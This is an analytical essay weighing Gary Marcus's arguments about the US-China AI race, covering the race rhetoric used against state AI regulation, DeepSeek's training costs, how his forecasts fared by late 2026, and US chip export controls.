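# Gary Marcus on the US-China AI race

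## How the China race is used to argue against AI regulation

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a long-standing critic of the technology behind chatbots. He founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought. In May 2023 he testified before the US Senate on AI oversight alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

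Marcus criticizes large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many developers expect LLMs to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable and flexible as people across most intellectual tasks, but Marcus doubts it. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), he argued that LLMs invent facts, work unreliably with outside tools and change from month to month, and that making them larger had fixed only some of these faults. He still makes the complaint about invented facts, but the one about tools is out of date, since current LLMs routinely operate other software on their own.

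The race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. In its strong form, the winner also gains lasting economic and military dominance. On this view, safety rules help China because they slow American companies. Marcus thinks neither country can win, since each can soon copy the other's models, but much of his criticism concerns how the framing is used within the United States.

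### Marcus's argument

Marcus's accusation, developed over several years, is that companies persuade officials that the first country to reach the next model will gain decisive power. In his account, officials then see regulation as surrender and do not write the rules, and the public, which the rules would have protected, bears the harms.

In a short 2023 post, *The US and China want different things, right?*, Marcus wrote that "the number one reason" he heard for not regulating AI was that regulation would let China beat the United States and put the technology to worse uses, such as surveilling its citizens. He replied sarcastically, "We would never do that. Right? Right?", and noted that American agencies were apparently already using such tools, with all their false alarms and biases. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does not show that the people he was answering were wrong to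 worry about a Chinese lead.

The "Dud" essay makes a more careful argument, tracing two policies to the doubtful premise that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) is more or less AGI already, or soon will be. Abroad, Marcus argued, this premise lay behind the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China and investment there, and behind much of the tension between the two governments. At home, it put pressure on Washington to let American AI develop as fast as possible, which held up rules on privacy, bias, data transparency and misinformation. If the premise turned out to be false, the country would have accepted weak consumer protection and "needless extra tension with China", possibly even a war over Taiwan, for no good reason. Marcus wrote that he was not calling any particular policy wrong and that he found it hard to put odds on any of this.

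The "Dud" essay describes a mistake that nearly everyone was making, but a year later Marcus took a harsher tone and described a trick in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*. *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), an excerpt from the book, lists among the industry's tactics the "Oh no, China will get to GPT-5 first" mantra, which "many have spread around Washington". GPT-5 was then OpenAI's expected next model, and the mantra implied that it would change the world. Marcus argues that such talk makes the product sound more powerful than it is, lifts share prices and draws attention away from existing harms, such as misinformation and scams with faked voices. He says citizens bear the costs of these harms, while the companies do not pay "a nickel". In January 2025, he said in The Spectator Australia that reaching GPT-5 first might bring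 "better boilerplate text writing, but not military genius".

Marcus was right about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without any country gaining decisive power from it. His broader premise, that LLMs carry little strategic weight, has fared worse, partly because of evidence in an essay he co-wrote. In May 2026, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) described in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* how Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of its autonomous hacking ability, and wrote that the line between commercial AI and national-security capability "is collapsing". A model can matter to national security without giving any country a decisive lead, so the race framing does not follow. But nobody can now dismiss the first step of the race argument, that LLMs matter strategically, as talk about boilerplate.

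Marcus most recently criticized an executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. In an essay that month, he asked why Trump was "ramming through an AI policy that almost nobody, even in his own party, wants". He pointed to the belief that the AI race will have a single winner, which Trump had voiced at the signing. Marcus replied that AI chips lose their value so quickly that the real winner may be whichever country avoids ruining itself in "a foolish effort to win a race that can't be won".

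### Who has made the argument, and against what

Companies' use of the China race to argue against AI regulation is well documented. The fullest account is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article based largely on a forthcoming paper by its author and three colleagues. It starts in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a policy group with funding from Meta, made the same case in 2025 against what its chief executive called a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws.

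Transformer discloses that it has a stake too. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research organizations that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. But the testimony and the advertisements are public, so anyone can check them.

OpenAI made this argument most plainly in March 2025, when its vice president for global affairs sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). The first proposal was preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and asked for relief from them in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they burden only the American side.

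The submission goes further on copyright, where OpenAI wanted the government to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted works under fair use, which permits some uses without the owner's consent. Lehane wrote that Chinese developers would use such works whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." The argument has some force, because a rule that binds only one competitor gives the other an advantage. But the submission doesn't estimate how much the restricted data would improve a model, so it doesn't support the claim that the race would effectively be over. It also presents a dispute between American companies and American authors as a question of national survival and hardly considers the authors' claims.

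Altman made this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, at a hearing on how to win the race. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he described the American lead as "not a huge amount of time" and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Two years earlier, he had urged Congress to create a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. At the 2025 hearing, according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, its standards agency, to help develop standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), three said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think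 we need it. It can be helpful."

Later that month, House Republicans put into the budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing any state law that regulates AI. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state and local laws was holding back American companies in their competition with China, PBS reported. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers backed it. Inside Privacy counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

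The executive order came after Republicans failed a second time to pass preemption, this time in the annual defense bill. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. It makes three other complaints: fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, some state laws force ideological bias into models, and some reach beyond state borders. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, and called for a bill that would preempt them while sparing child safety rules and a few other areas. At the signing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters,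 "It is pass/fail versus China," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

The speakers disagree about the state of the race. Lehane wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". IANS's *Trump signs AI order to curb state rules* reported that, nine months later, the president said America was "leading everybody by a tremendous amount". Both wanted fewer state rules. Someone can consistently believe that a lead of any size is worth keeping, but then the argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead, and no news about China could ever count in favor of regulating.

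### Sincerity and influence

Marcus says that companies have used the China race to argue against AI regulation. He also infers that they do not mean it and that the argument has shaped policy, but neither inference is easy to show.

The most damaging evidence about the sincerity of the China argument dates from 2017. According to a New Yorker account repeated by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgment, and the pitch was for funding rather than lighter rules. Altman's turn between 2023 and 2025 may have been cynical, but it could equally have been a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model suggested that the American lead was smaller than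 people had supposed.

Some advocates surely believe the argument. Transformer grants that there are true believers "with legitimate concerns", and their fear that an authoritarian government with the best AI could dominate the rest of the world is a serious one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and he concludes that Washington should restrict chip exports more tightly. So the race framing can also support government restrictions, at least on trade. A company can sincerely hold a belief that it profits from, and in most of these cases outsiders can't tell whether it does. Marcus would do better to leave motives out, since they don't affect the quality of an argument.

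The evidence that the argument influences officials is mixed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the series of Senate hearings at which Marcus testified, finds that industry witnesses frequently invoked hostility between nations and that a number of senators then repeated the theme. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting there first. Yet the same administration imposed safety reporting requirements on AI companies. Trump rescinded them as one of his first acts, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Since officials can believe in the race and still regulate, Marcus's third step, from believing in the race to seeing regulation as surrender, requires something more, perhaps a prior dislike of regulation.

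Congress fits his account even less well. In the summer of 2025, the world's richest companies and the White House's technology advisers backed the China argument, but it won only one vote. According to Axios (2025), Republicans who opposed the ban thought their own states had valuable AI rules and feared for popular internet grants. Sonnenfeld and colleagues write that after Mythos, even the Trump White House was reportedly considering a system for vetting advanced models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs, an idea Marcus had proposed to the Senate in 2023. The race argument seems to have worked best where one person could act alone, and even there it could fail when a model frightened people enough.

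The "Dud" diagnosis is also flawed because it makes everything depend on an inflated view of LLMs. Zuckerberg was using China to fend off regulation in 2018, years before ChatGPT. And several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", which is close to Marcus's own view. These advisers still want to win the race, which they define as getting the world to run on American chips and software. Washington is therefore already partly persuaded that LLMs will not become AGI, and persuading it fully would not defeat the China argument against regulation.

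Marcus's practical case against preemption does not depend on his views about China, so it would hold even if he were wrong about them. In May 2025, Hester and Marcus (2025) attacked the ten-year ban in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* without mentioning China. Katie Fry Hester is a Maryland state senator, and the article mainly objects that the ban would have erased election deepfake laws in twenty states, Colorado's rules for automated decisions about consumers and employees, and every state privacy law, with no federal standard to replace them. It also cites the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, and objects to the lobbying behind closed doors. In an appeal that November, republished by the site Naked Capitalism, Marcus likewise based his opposition to the draft of Trump's order on child safety and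 the absence of federal rules. However, this case does not answer the argument about China, which the ban's supporters cared about most.

Opponents of AI regulation make an argument about the patchwork of state laws that has some merit, and Marcus has come to agree with part of it. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted just under 150. Sonnenfeld and colleagues concede that fifty state laws against the same harm multiply the cost of compliance "without proportional improvement", and that many of the bills duplicate existing law. They still reject broad federal preemption because it would remove protections against harms such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They might accept a narrow version if a federal minimum provided the same protections as the state laws it replaced.

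None of those costs depends on China, though. They would hurt the US in the race only if they slowed the leading companies enough to matter among many other inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes the race seriously and concludes that the effect of safety rules is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That answer seems stronger than Marcus's because the other side can accept it while giving up much less.

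### Regulation as a way to win

Marcus once tried a reply of this kind himself. In April 2023 Marcus, in *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI*, argued that a country could lose by regulating too little. He set out his premises in order and invited readers to attack them. Slightly condensed, they run:

1. Regulation sometimes helps technology. Environmental rules spurred electric cars, and a 1966 restriction on the US Army's use of fixed-wing aircraft presumably spurred better helicopters.
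2. GPT-5 will not be AGI, so reaching it first will not directly bring either country to AGI first.
3. The large gaps in current systems are truthfulness and reliable obedience to any set of values.
4. Neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules of reasoning, might close those gaps, but it is out of fashion and investors neglect it.
5. No Western law requires companies to close them, market pressure may not suffice, and much of the American technology world resists regulation.
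6. China's leaders can impose what rules they like, and they insist that chatbots follow the Communist Party's views.
7. To obey, Chinese companies may have to solve a version of the problem of controlling what an AI says, at first with cheap manual labor and eventually with neurosymbolic AI.
8. That investment could carry China past the West.

Marcus said he found the idea of censorship spurring progress distasteful. He wanted the West to encourage progress instead through very high standards of truth and strong penalties when LLMs defame people or spread harmful misinformation on a large scale.

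This argument relies on race logic, so its conclusion persuades only readers who mind being beaten by China, a worry Marcus mocked in his other post that year. There is nothing wrong with arguing from an opponent's premises. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, does the same at much greater length, accepting for the sake of argument that national security comes first and then denying that deregulation serves it. But someone who defends a rule only because it will help America win has no defense left if the rule turns out to slow America down. Most of the rules Marcus wants, such as those on privacy or deepfakes, have good justifications unrelated to speed.

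The first premise is true as stated, because it only has to hold "sometimes". Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can induce cleaner technology. But Abiri also says that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and pollution rules set a measurable target that engineers can work toward. A standard of truth for chatbots is much vaguer, and it might produce better systems or merely more cautious ones. Marcus has since moved toward the conventional view. In the May 2026 essay, he, Sonnenfeld and colleagues write that more regulation generally protects people better "but reduces economic competitiveness", though they allow that basic disclosure rules can build the trust that keeps people using AI.

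Marcus had warned of China overtaking the United States, and so far it has mostly caught up. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published in 2026, puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from more than a year. In *China has all but caught up*, published in July 2026, Marcus judged a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, to be largely on a par with the best American ones.

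There is no evidence of the mechanism he proposed. China closed the gap using LLMs, the technology he expected it to outgrow, and in the summer of 2026 he gave a different explanation in *China catches up*, that "the basic approach is easily replicated". His list of questions for Congress about the lost lead covered subsidies, espionage, immigration policy and weak protection of trade secrets, but not censorship. The Party's rules may have taught Chinese engineers something useful about controlling a model's output, but Marcus no longer argues this. If copying explains how China caught up, looser rules in America would not have preserved the lead.

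## What DeepSeek showed about who leads in AI

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, an LLM that performed about as well as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering and performed nearly as well as o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had announced in September. DeepSeek let anyone download the trained parameters of both models and said V3's final training run cost under $6 million. On January 27, as investors reacted, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

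DeepSeek also published its method for training R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers started from V3's base model, had it write 16 answers to each problem in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and checked the answers automatically. They then adjusted the model to make answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. This training used no human examples of good reasoning, and it raised an early version's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

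### What Marcus concluded

Marcus (2025) wrote in *China just redefined the global AI race* on January 27 that the race for supremacy "is over, at least for now, and the U.S. didn't win". He thought the Chinese models had ended any pretense of a decisive American lead and had made LLMs much cheaper to train. He also thought almost nobody still had a moat, a lasting advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, so new technical leads would last months or weeks.

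But Marcus did not think China had won. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's improvements and the two countries to end up roughly tied. Four days later, in *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, Marcus (2025) added that R1 was "not smarter than earlier models, just trained more cheaply" and brought AGI no closer. In a shorter version for his newsletter, he noted that R1 did not solve hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make up.

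DeepSeek's own tests support most of this. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1 answered 30.1% correctly, compared with 47.0% for o1. "Not smarter" is fair as a comparison with o1, though R1 was far better at mathematics than V3, which scored 39.2% on the AIME. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that OpenAI had already shown results from o3, a much stronger model, and that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. So American companies were still ahead, and some of the shock came from DeepSeek being Chinese.

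### What V3 cost

One number in Marcus's first essay does not hold up. He wrote that V3 had required "only roughly 1/50th of the training costs of previous models". DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU hours, a GPU hour being one AI chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the sum is:

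2.788 million GPU hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from the sizes of V3 and its training data.

Earlier models would have had to cost about $280 million each for V3 to have cost a fiftieth as much. *LLMs4All* (2025) cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, 9 to 18 times V3's figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 equaled or beat, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 took, and Llama was trained on better chips. Patel and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars.

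So a tenth is a much better estimate than a fiftieth, and it is roughly what you would expect from the normal pace of improvement. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so at that rate it would need about 11 times less computing power.

DeepSeek itself said that the $5.576 million covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledges. The figure doesn't include the cost of buying the chips either. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They compared the headline figure to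 quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU hours for R1, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, but that covers only turning V3 into R1.

Marcus's argument still holds after the correction, since a tenth of the cost is low enough to let a rival catch up. But the correction limits who the rivals can be. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories in the world had optimized their training as well as DeepSeek. DeepSeek showed that a rich and very skilled latecomer could join the leaders, which is a somewhat weaker claim than "almost no moat left whatsoever".

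### Why Marcus thinks nobody can win

In his December 2025 essay against Trump's executive order, Marcus generalized from DeepSeek's example to argue that the race will have no winner. American and Chinese companies build LLMs with largely the same methods, and when one finds an improvement, the others soon copy it. Each country also protects its home market, so neither side's companies can drive the other's out of business. He compared the likely result to Coke and Pepsi, two similar products that share a market.

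There is good evidence that Chinese and Western labs copy each other quickly. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had trained partly on the output of OpenAI's models, in violation of OpenAI's terms of service. They also expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

The premise of protected home markets is weaker, and Marcus's other writing undercuts it. In the autumn of 2025 he warned that cheap Chinese models could hurt the US economy, and by the following summer he thought it was happening. He wrote that a price war with Chinese companies "may wreck the U.S. AI industry" because the enormous investments in data centers would never pay off. That could hardly happen if American companies had their home market to themselves. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reported that more American companies were using cheap Chinese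 models, and that even Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its products. Marcus can still consistently hold that nobody will win and that America could lose a lot of money trying. But the outcome might then resemble a price war that ruins one side more than the rivalry between Coke and Pepsi.

A more serious limit of the comparison is that Coke and Pepsi compete almost entirely for market share, whereas governments care about AI mainly for what it can do, including in war and espionage. Two countries could split the market evenly while one had much better tools for breaking into the other's computers.

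These tools now exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The best American models were more than half a year ahead of it at this. Computing power is also divided much less evenly than model quality. By the same group's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so American companies can run many more copies of a model at once. This doesn't prove that a lead of a few months is decisive, but it does mean that Marcus has to show that such a lead is worth little, and he can't show that from the state of the market.

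### How his forecasts have done

Marcus made eight forecasts in his January 2025 essays that can be compared with the state of AI in December 2026. He gave most of them three years to come true, so some of the outcomes could still change.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The US and China will be roughly tied | Mostly held |
| Any lead will be short-lived | Held |
| Models will become cheaper | Held |
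| Hallucinations and unreliability will persist | Held, but vague |
| Advances will be more incremental than before | Failed |
| Price wars will keep AI labs from making money | Failed on revenue, open on profit |
| Nvidia will take a serious hit | Right for a day, then wrong |
| Neither country will reach AGI by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Marcus looked back at what he had written about DeepSeek. He listed his warnings and concluded, "That's basically what has happened." His list did not include two of the forecasts in the table, the one about incremental advances and the one about AGI.

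Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, these comparisons roughly measure the gap between the countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports how many days before each open release a public closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

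Other measurements are less favorable to China. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true American lead longer.

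None of these measurements puts China ahead, so "tie" was a little too strong, as was Marcus's July judgment that Kimi K3 was largely on a par with the best American models. The countries also may no longer be converging, since the gap was already only about four months when he made the forecast. But he mainly argued that neither country would take a decisive lead that lasted for years, and on these tests neither has. He deserves credit for that forecast, which most people in Washington did not share.

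Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen steeply, as Marcus expected. He also wrote that innovations like DeepSeek's were driving prices "almost to zero", which has not happened for the best models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's prices matched those of one of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic could still charge twice as much for a model that scored only slightly higher.

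Models still make mistakes, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that they could not yet do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Marcus predicted that errors would persist but did not say how many or how serious, so almost any imperfect system would have satisfied his forecast.

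Marcus's worst forecast was that advances would be incremental. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour half the time, and by November 2026 the figure was up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index that was above the earlier trend.

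Marcus predicted that AI progress would slow down, but it sped up. A defender could point out that METR's measure counts a task as within a model's reach even if the model fails at it half the time, so it doesn't show that models are reliable. That supports his forecast about errors, but not his forecast of a slowdown. Few people expected progress this fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that even AI experts had underestimated its pace, as had Todd himself, though he was more bullish than they were.

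**Lab finances.** In January 2025 Marcus put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $5 billion, wrote that the economics "simply no longer make sense" and suggested that the company might become "the WeWork of AI", a reference to the office-rental company whose value collapsed. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. Marcus had also said that nobody should be surprised if the valuations of such companies dropped steeply. OpenAI was then seeking a valuation of up to $340 billion. Eighteen months later, he doubted whether OpenAI and Anthropic could manage trillion-dollar stock offerings.

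In July 2026 Marcus still described both as mostly losing money despite their revenue, and he may yet be right that they cannot earn enough to justify what they spend. But he argued that the lack of a technical moat would lead to price wars, and that price wars would leave little profit. The second step is doubtful. Interconnects offers the best reply, which is that the leading closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", so open models are always catching up. A company whose lead lasts only three months can charge for it during that time, and can keep charging if it keeps producing new leads. Marcus was right that rivals would copy each model quickly, but he seems to have underestimated how much customers would pay to have the best one before then.

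Marcus warned in his newsletter that Nvidia "could soon take a serious hit" because companies would need fewer chips and could manage with weaker ones. The stock fell just afterward, but his reasoning has failed so far. Companies used the gains in efficiency to train and run more AI instead of buying fewer chips, much as Patel and colleagues argued that same week. Ma reported in June 2026 that the largest technology companies would probably spend more than $700 billion that year on data centers, chips and other infrastructure, and according to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Some of the growth has gone to competing chips, including those Broadcom helps Google make. In his July list, Marcus wrote only that Nvidia "would be vulnerable", which is easier to defend than his original warning.

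Marcus's forecast that neither the US nor China will reach AGI by the end of 2027 has 13 months left. It looks less likely to hold now than when he made it. People define AGI differently, so even in 2028 they may well disagree about whether he was right.

Marcus predicted the competition between the two countries well, but the technology and the business badly. This matters for his wider case because he treats the state of the competition as a result of the technology and the business. He expected a tie partly because he thought LLMs were running out of room to improve, which would let everyone reach the same plateau. Instead, both countries' models improved very quickly and stayed close together. "Basically what has happened" therefore fairly describes only the US-China half of his essays.

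### Regaining the lead

In January 2025, Marcus wrote that the only hope for the United States "to regain a clear lead" was for a government agency, a company or an academic lab to look beyond LLMs, and that the country that "best fosters true innovation" would win the race to AGI. He also wanted Congress to ask whether America would still be ahead if Meta had not released its LLMs openly, since DeepSeek had reportedly started by retraining one of them. Marcus still partly treated AI as a race, since his complaint was that America had picked the wrong technology to win it.

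The advice is also hard to reconcile with his argument about moats. He recommended investing in newer and more reliable techniques that would be "more difficult to copy", but he did not explain why they would be. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, and DeepSeek still came close to matching it within about four months. A better method that did not rely on LLMs might deserve public money for its own sake, but if it worked, Chinese engineers would have good reason to study it too. In July 2026 Marcus suggested giving up the contest and making AI a global public good, which would not depend on keeping the new methods secret.

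## Marcus's objections to export controls

Chinese engineers can copy a training method from a published paper, but they can't quickly reproduce a factory that makes advanced chips. The US government has therefore tried to slow Chinese AI mainly through export controls, which require a license to supply certain technology to foreign buyers or users. Marcus thinks the controls on AI chips have backfired, because they push China to build its own chips and because scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. He also thinks the lead that the controls protect is brief and worth little.

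### The law Marcus blames

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Marcus wrote that the CHIPS Act, "which was designed to slow China in the AI race", might turn out to be one of the worst backfires in history. In July 2026 he listed the failure of the "CHIPS act" among his successful forecasts. But the 2022 law mainly subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Companies that take the money accept limits on expanding advanced production in China, though the law doesn't stop anyone from selling chips there.

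Marcus objects to restrictions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS announced them a few months after the CHIPS Act passed (Phenomenal World, 2025). The restrictions are easy to confuse with the act, and Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* introduced them as aligned with it.

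The rules have changed several times since:

- October 2022: BIS restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It tightened the limits a year later.
- January 2025: In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to much of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accept security conditions.
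- May 2025: The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule by announcing that it would not enforce it. An older requirement survived, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters a year later: they need a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at a site abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023.
- December 2025: Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-best chip, with the government taking 25% of the sales, as Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) reported. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
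- November 2026: A new rule required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) gives November 19 as the date it took effect. Until then, Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

Marcus's mistake does not weaken his argument, because readers can substitute "export controls" wherever he wrote "CHIPS Act", and he had correctly attributed the chip limits to the Biden administration in 2023. But the mistake would mislead anyone who acted on it, because repealing the CHIPS Act would cut support for American factories and leave the restrictions on China in place.

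### China's own chips

Marcus says he warned several people in the Biden administration in the summer of 2023 that the controls could backfire, most obviously by encouraging China to make its own chips. By his account, this objection predates DeepSeek, although in the essay he published that August he mentioned only tension between the two countries. He grants that White House officials foresaw the problem and thought the delay was worth it.

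In January 2025 Marcus admitted that the surge he had expected had not come. He wrote that producing equivalents of Nvidia's H100 was "a big multi-year job, far from complete", and that China had instead caught up by working around the shortage.

Other analysts share his worry. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concludes that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* points to a $47 billion chip fund that Beijing launched in May 2024. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025, even as overall chip investment dipped.

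The controls probably sped up China's domestic chip program, but they did not start it. The Cipher Brief puts the Chinese government's support for semiconductors at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, a period that began eight years before the October 2022 rules. Beijing also wants domestic chips whether or not Washington sells it American ones. In August 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and the next month the Chinese government barred its companies from buying Nvidia products. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) takes this as evidence that the American ban had given China exactly what it wanted. But if Beijing will turn away American chips to protect its own chipmakers, lifting the controls won't end the program either. The first objection is therefore a better argument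 against imposing the controls in 2022 than for removing them now.

Despite the spending, Chinese companies still could not build the machines needed for the most advanced chips, according to The Cipher Brief. When Trump approved the sale of the H200, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose staff opposed the sale, told followers that the chip would "outperform anything China can make until 2028", Quartz reported. Fist's colleague Alec Stapp said the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20.

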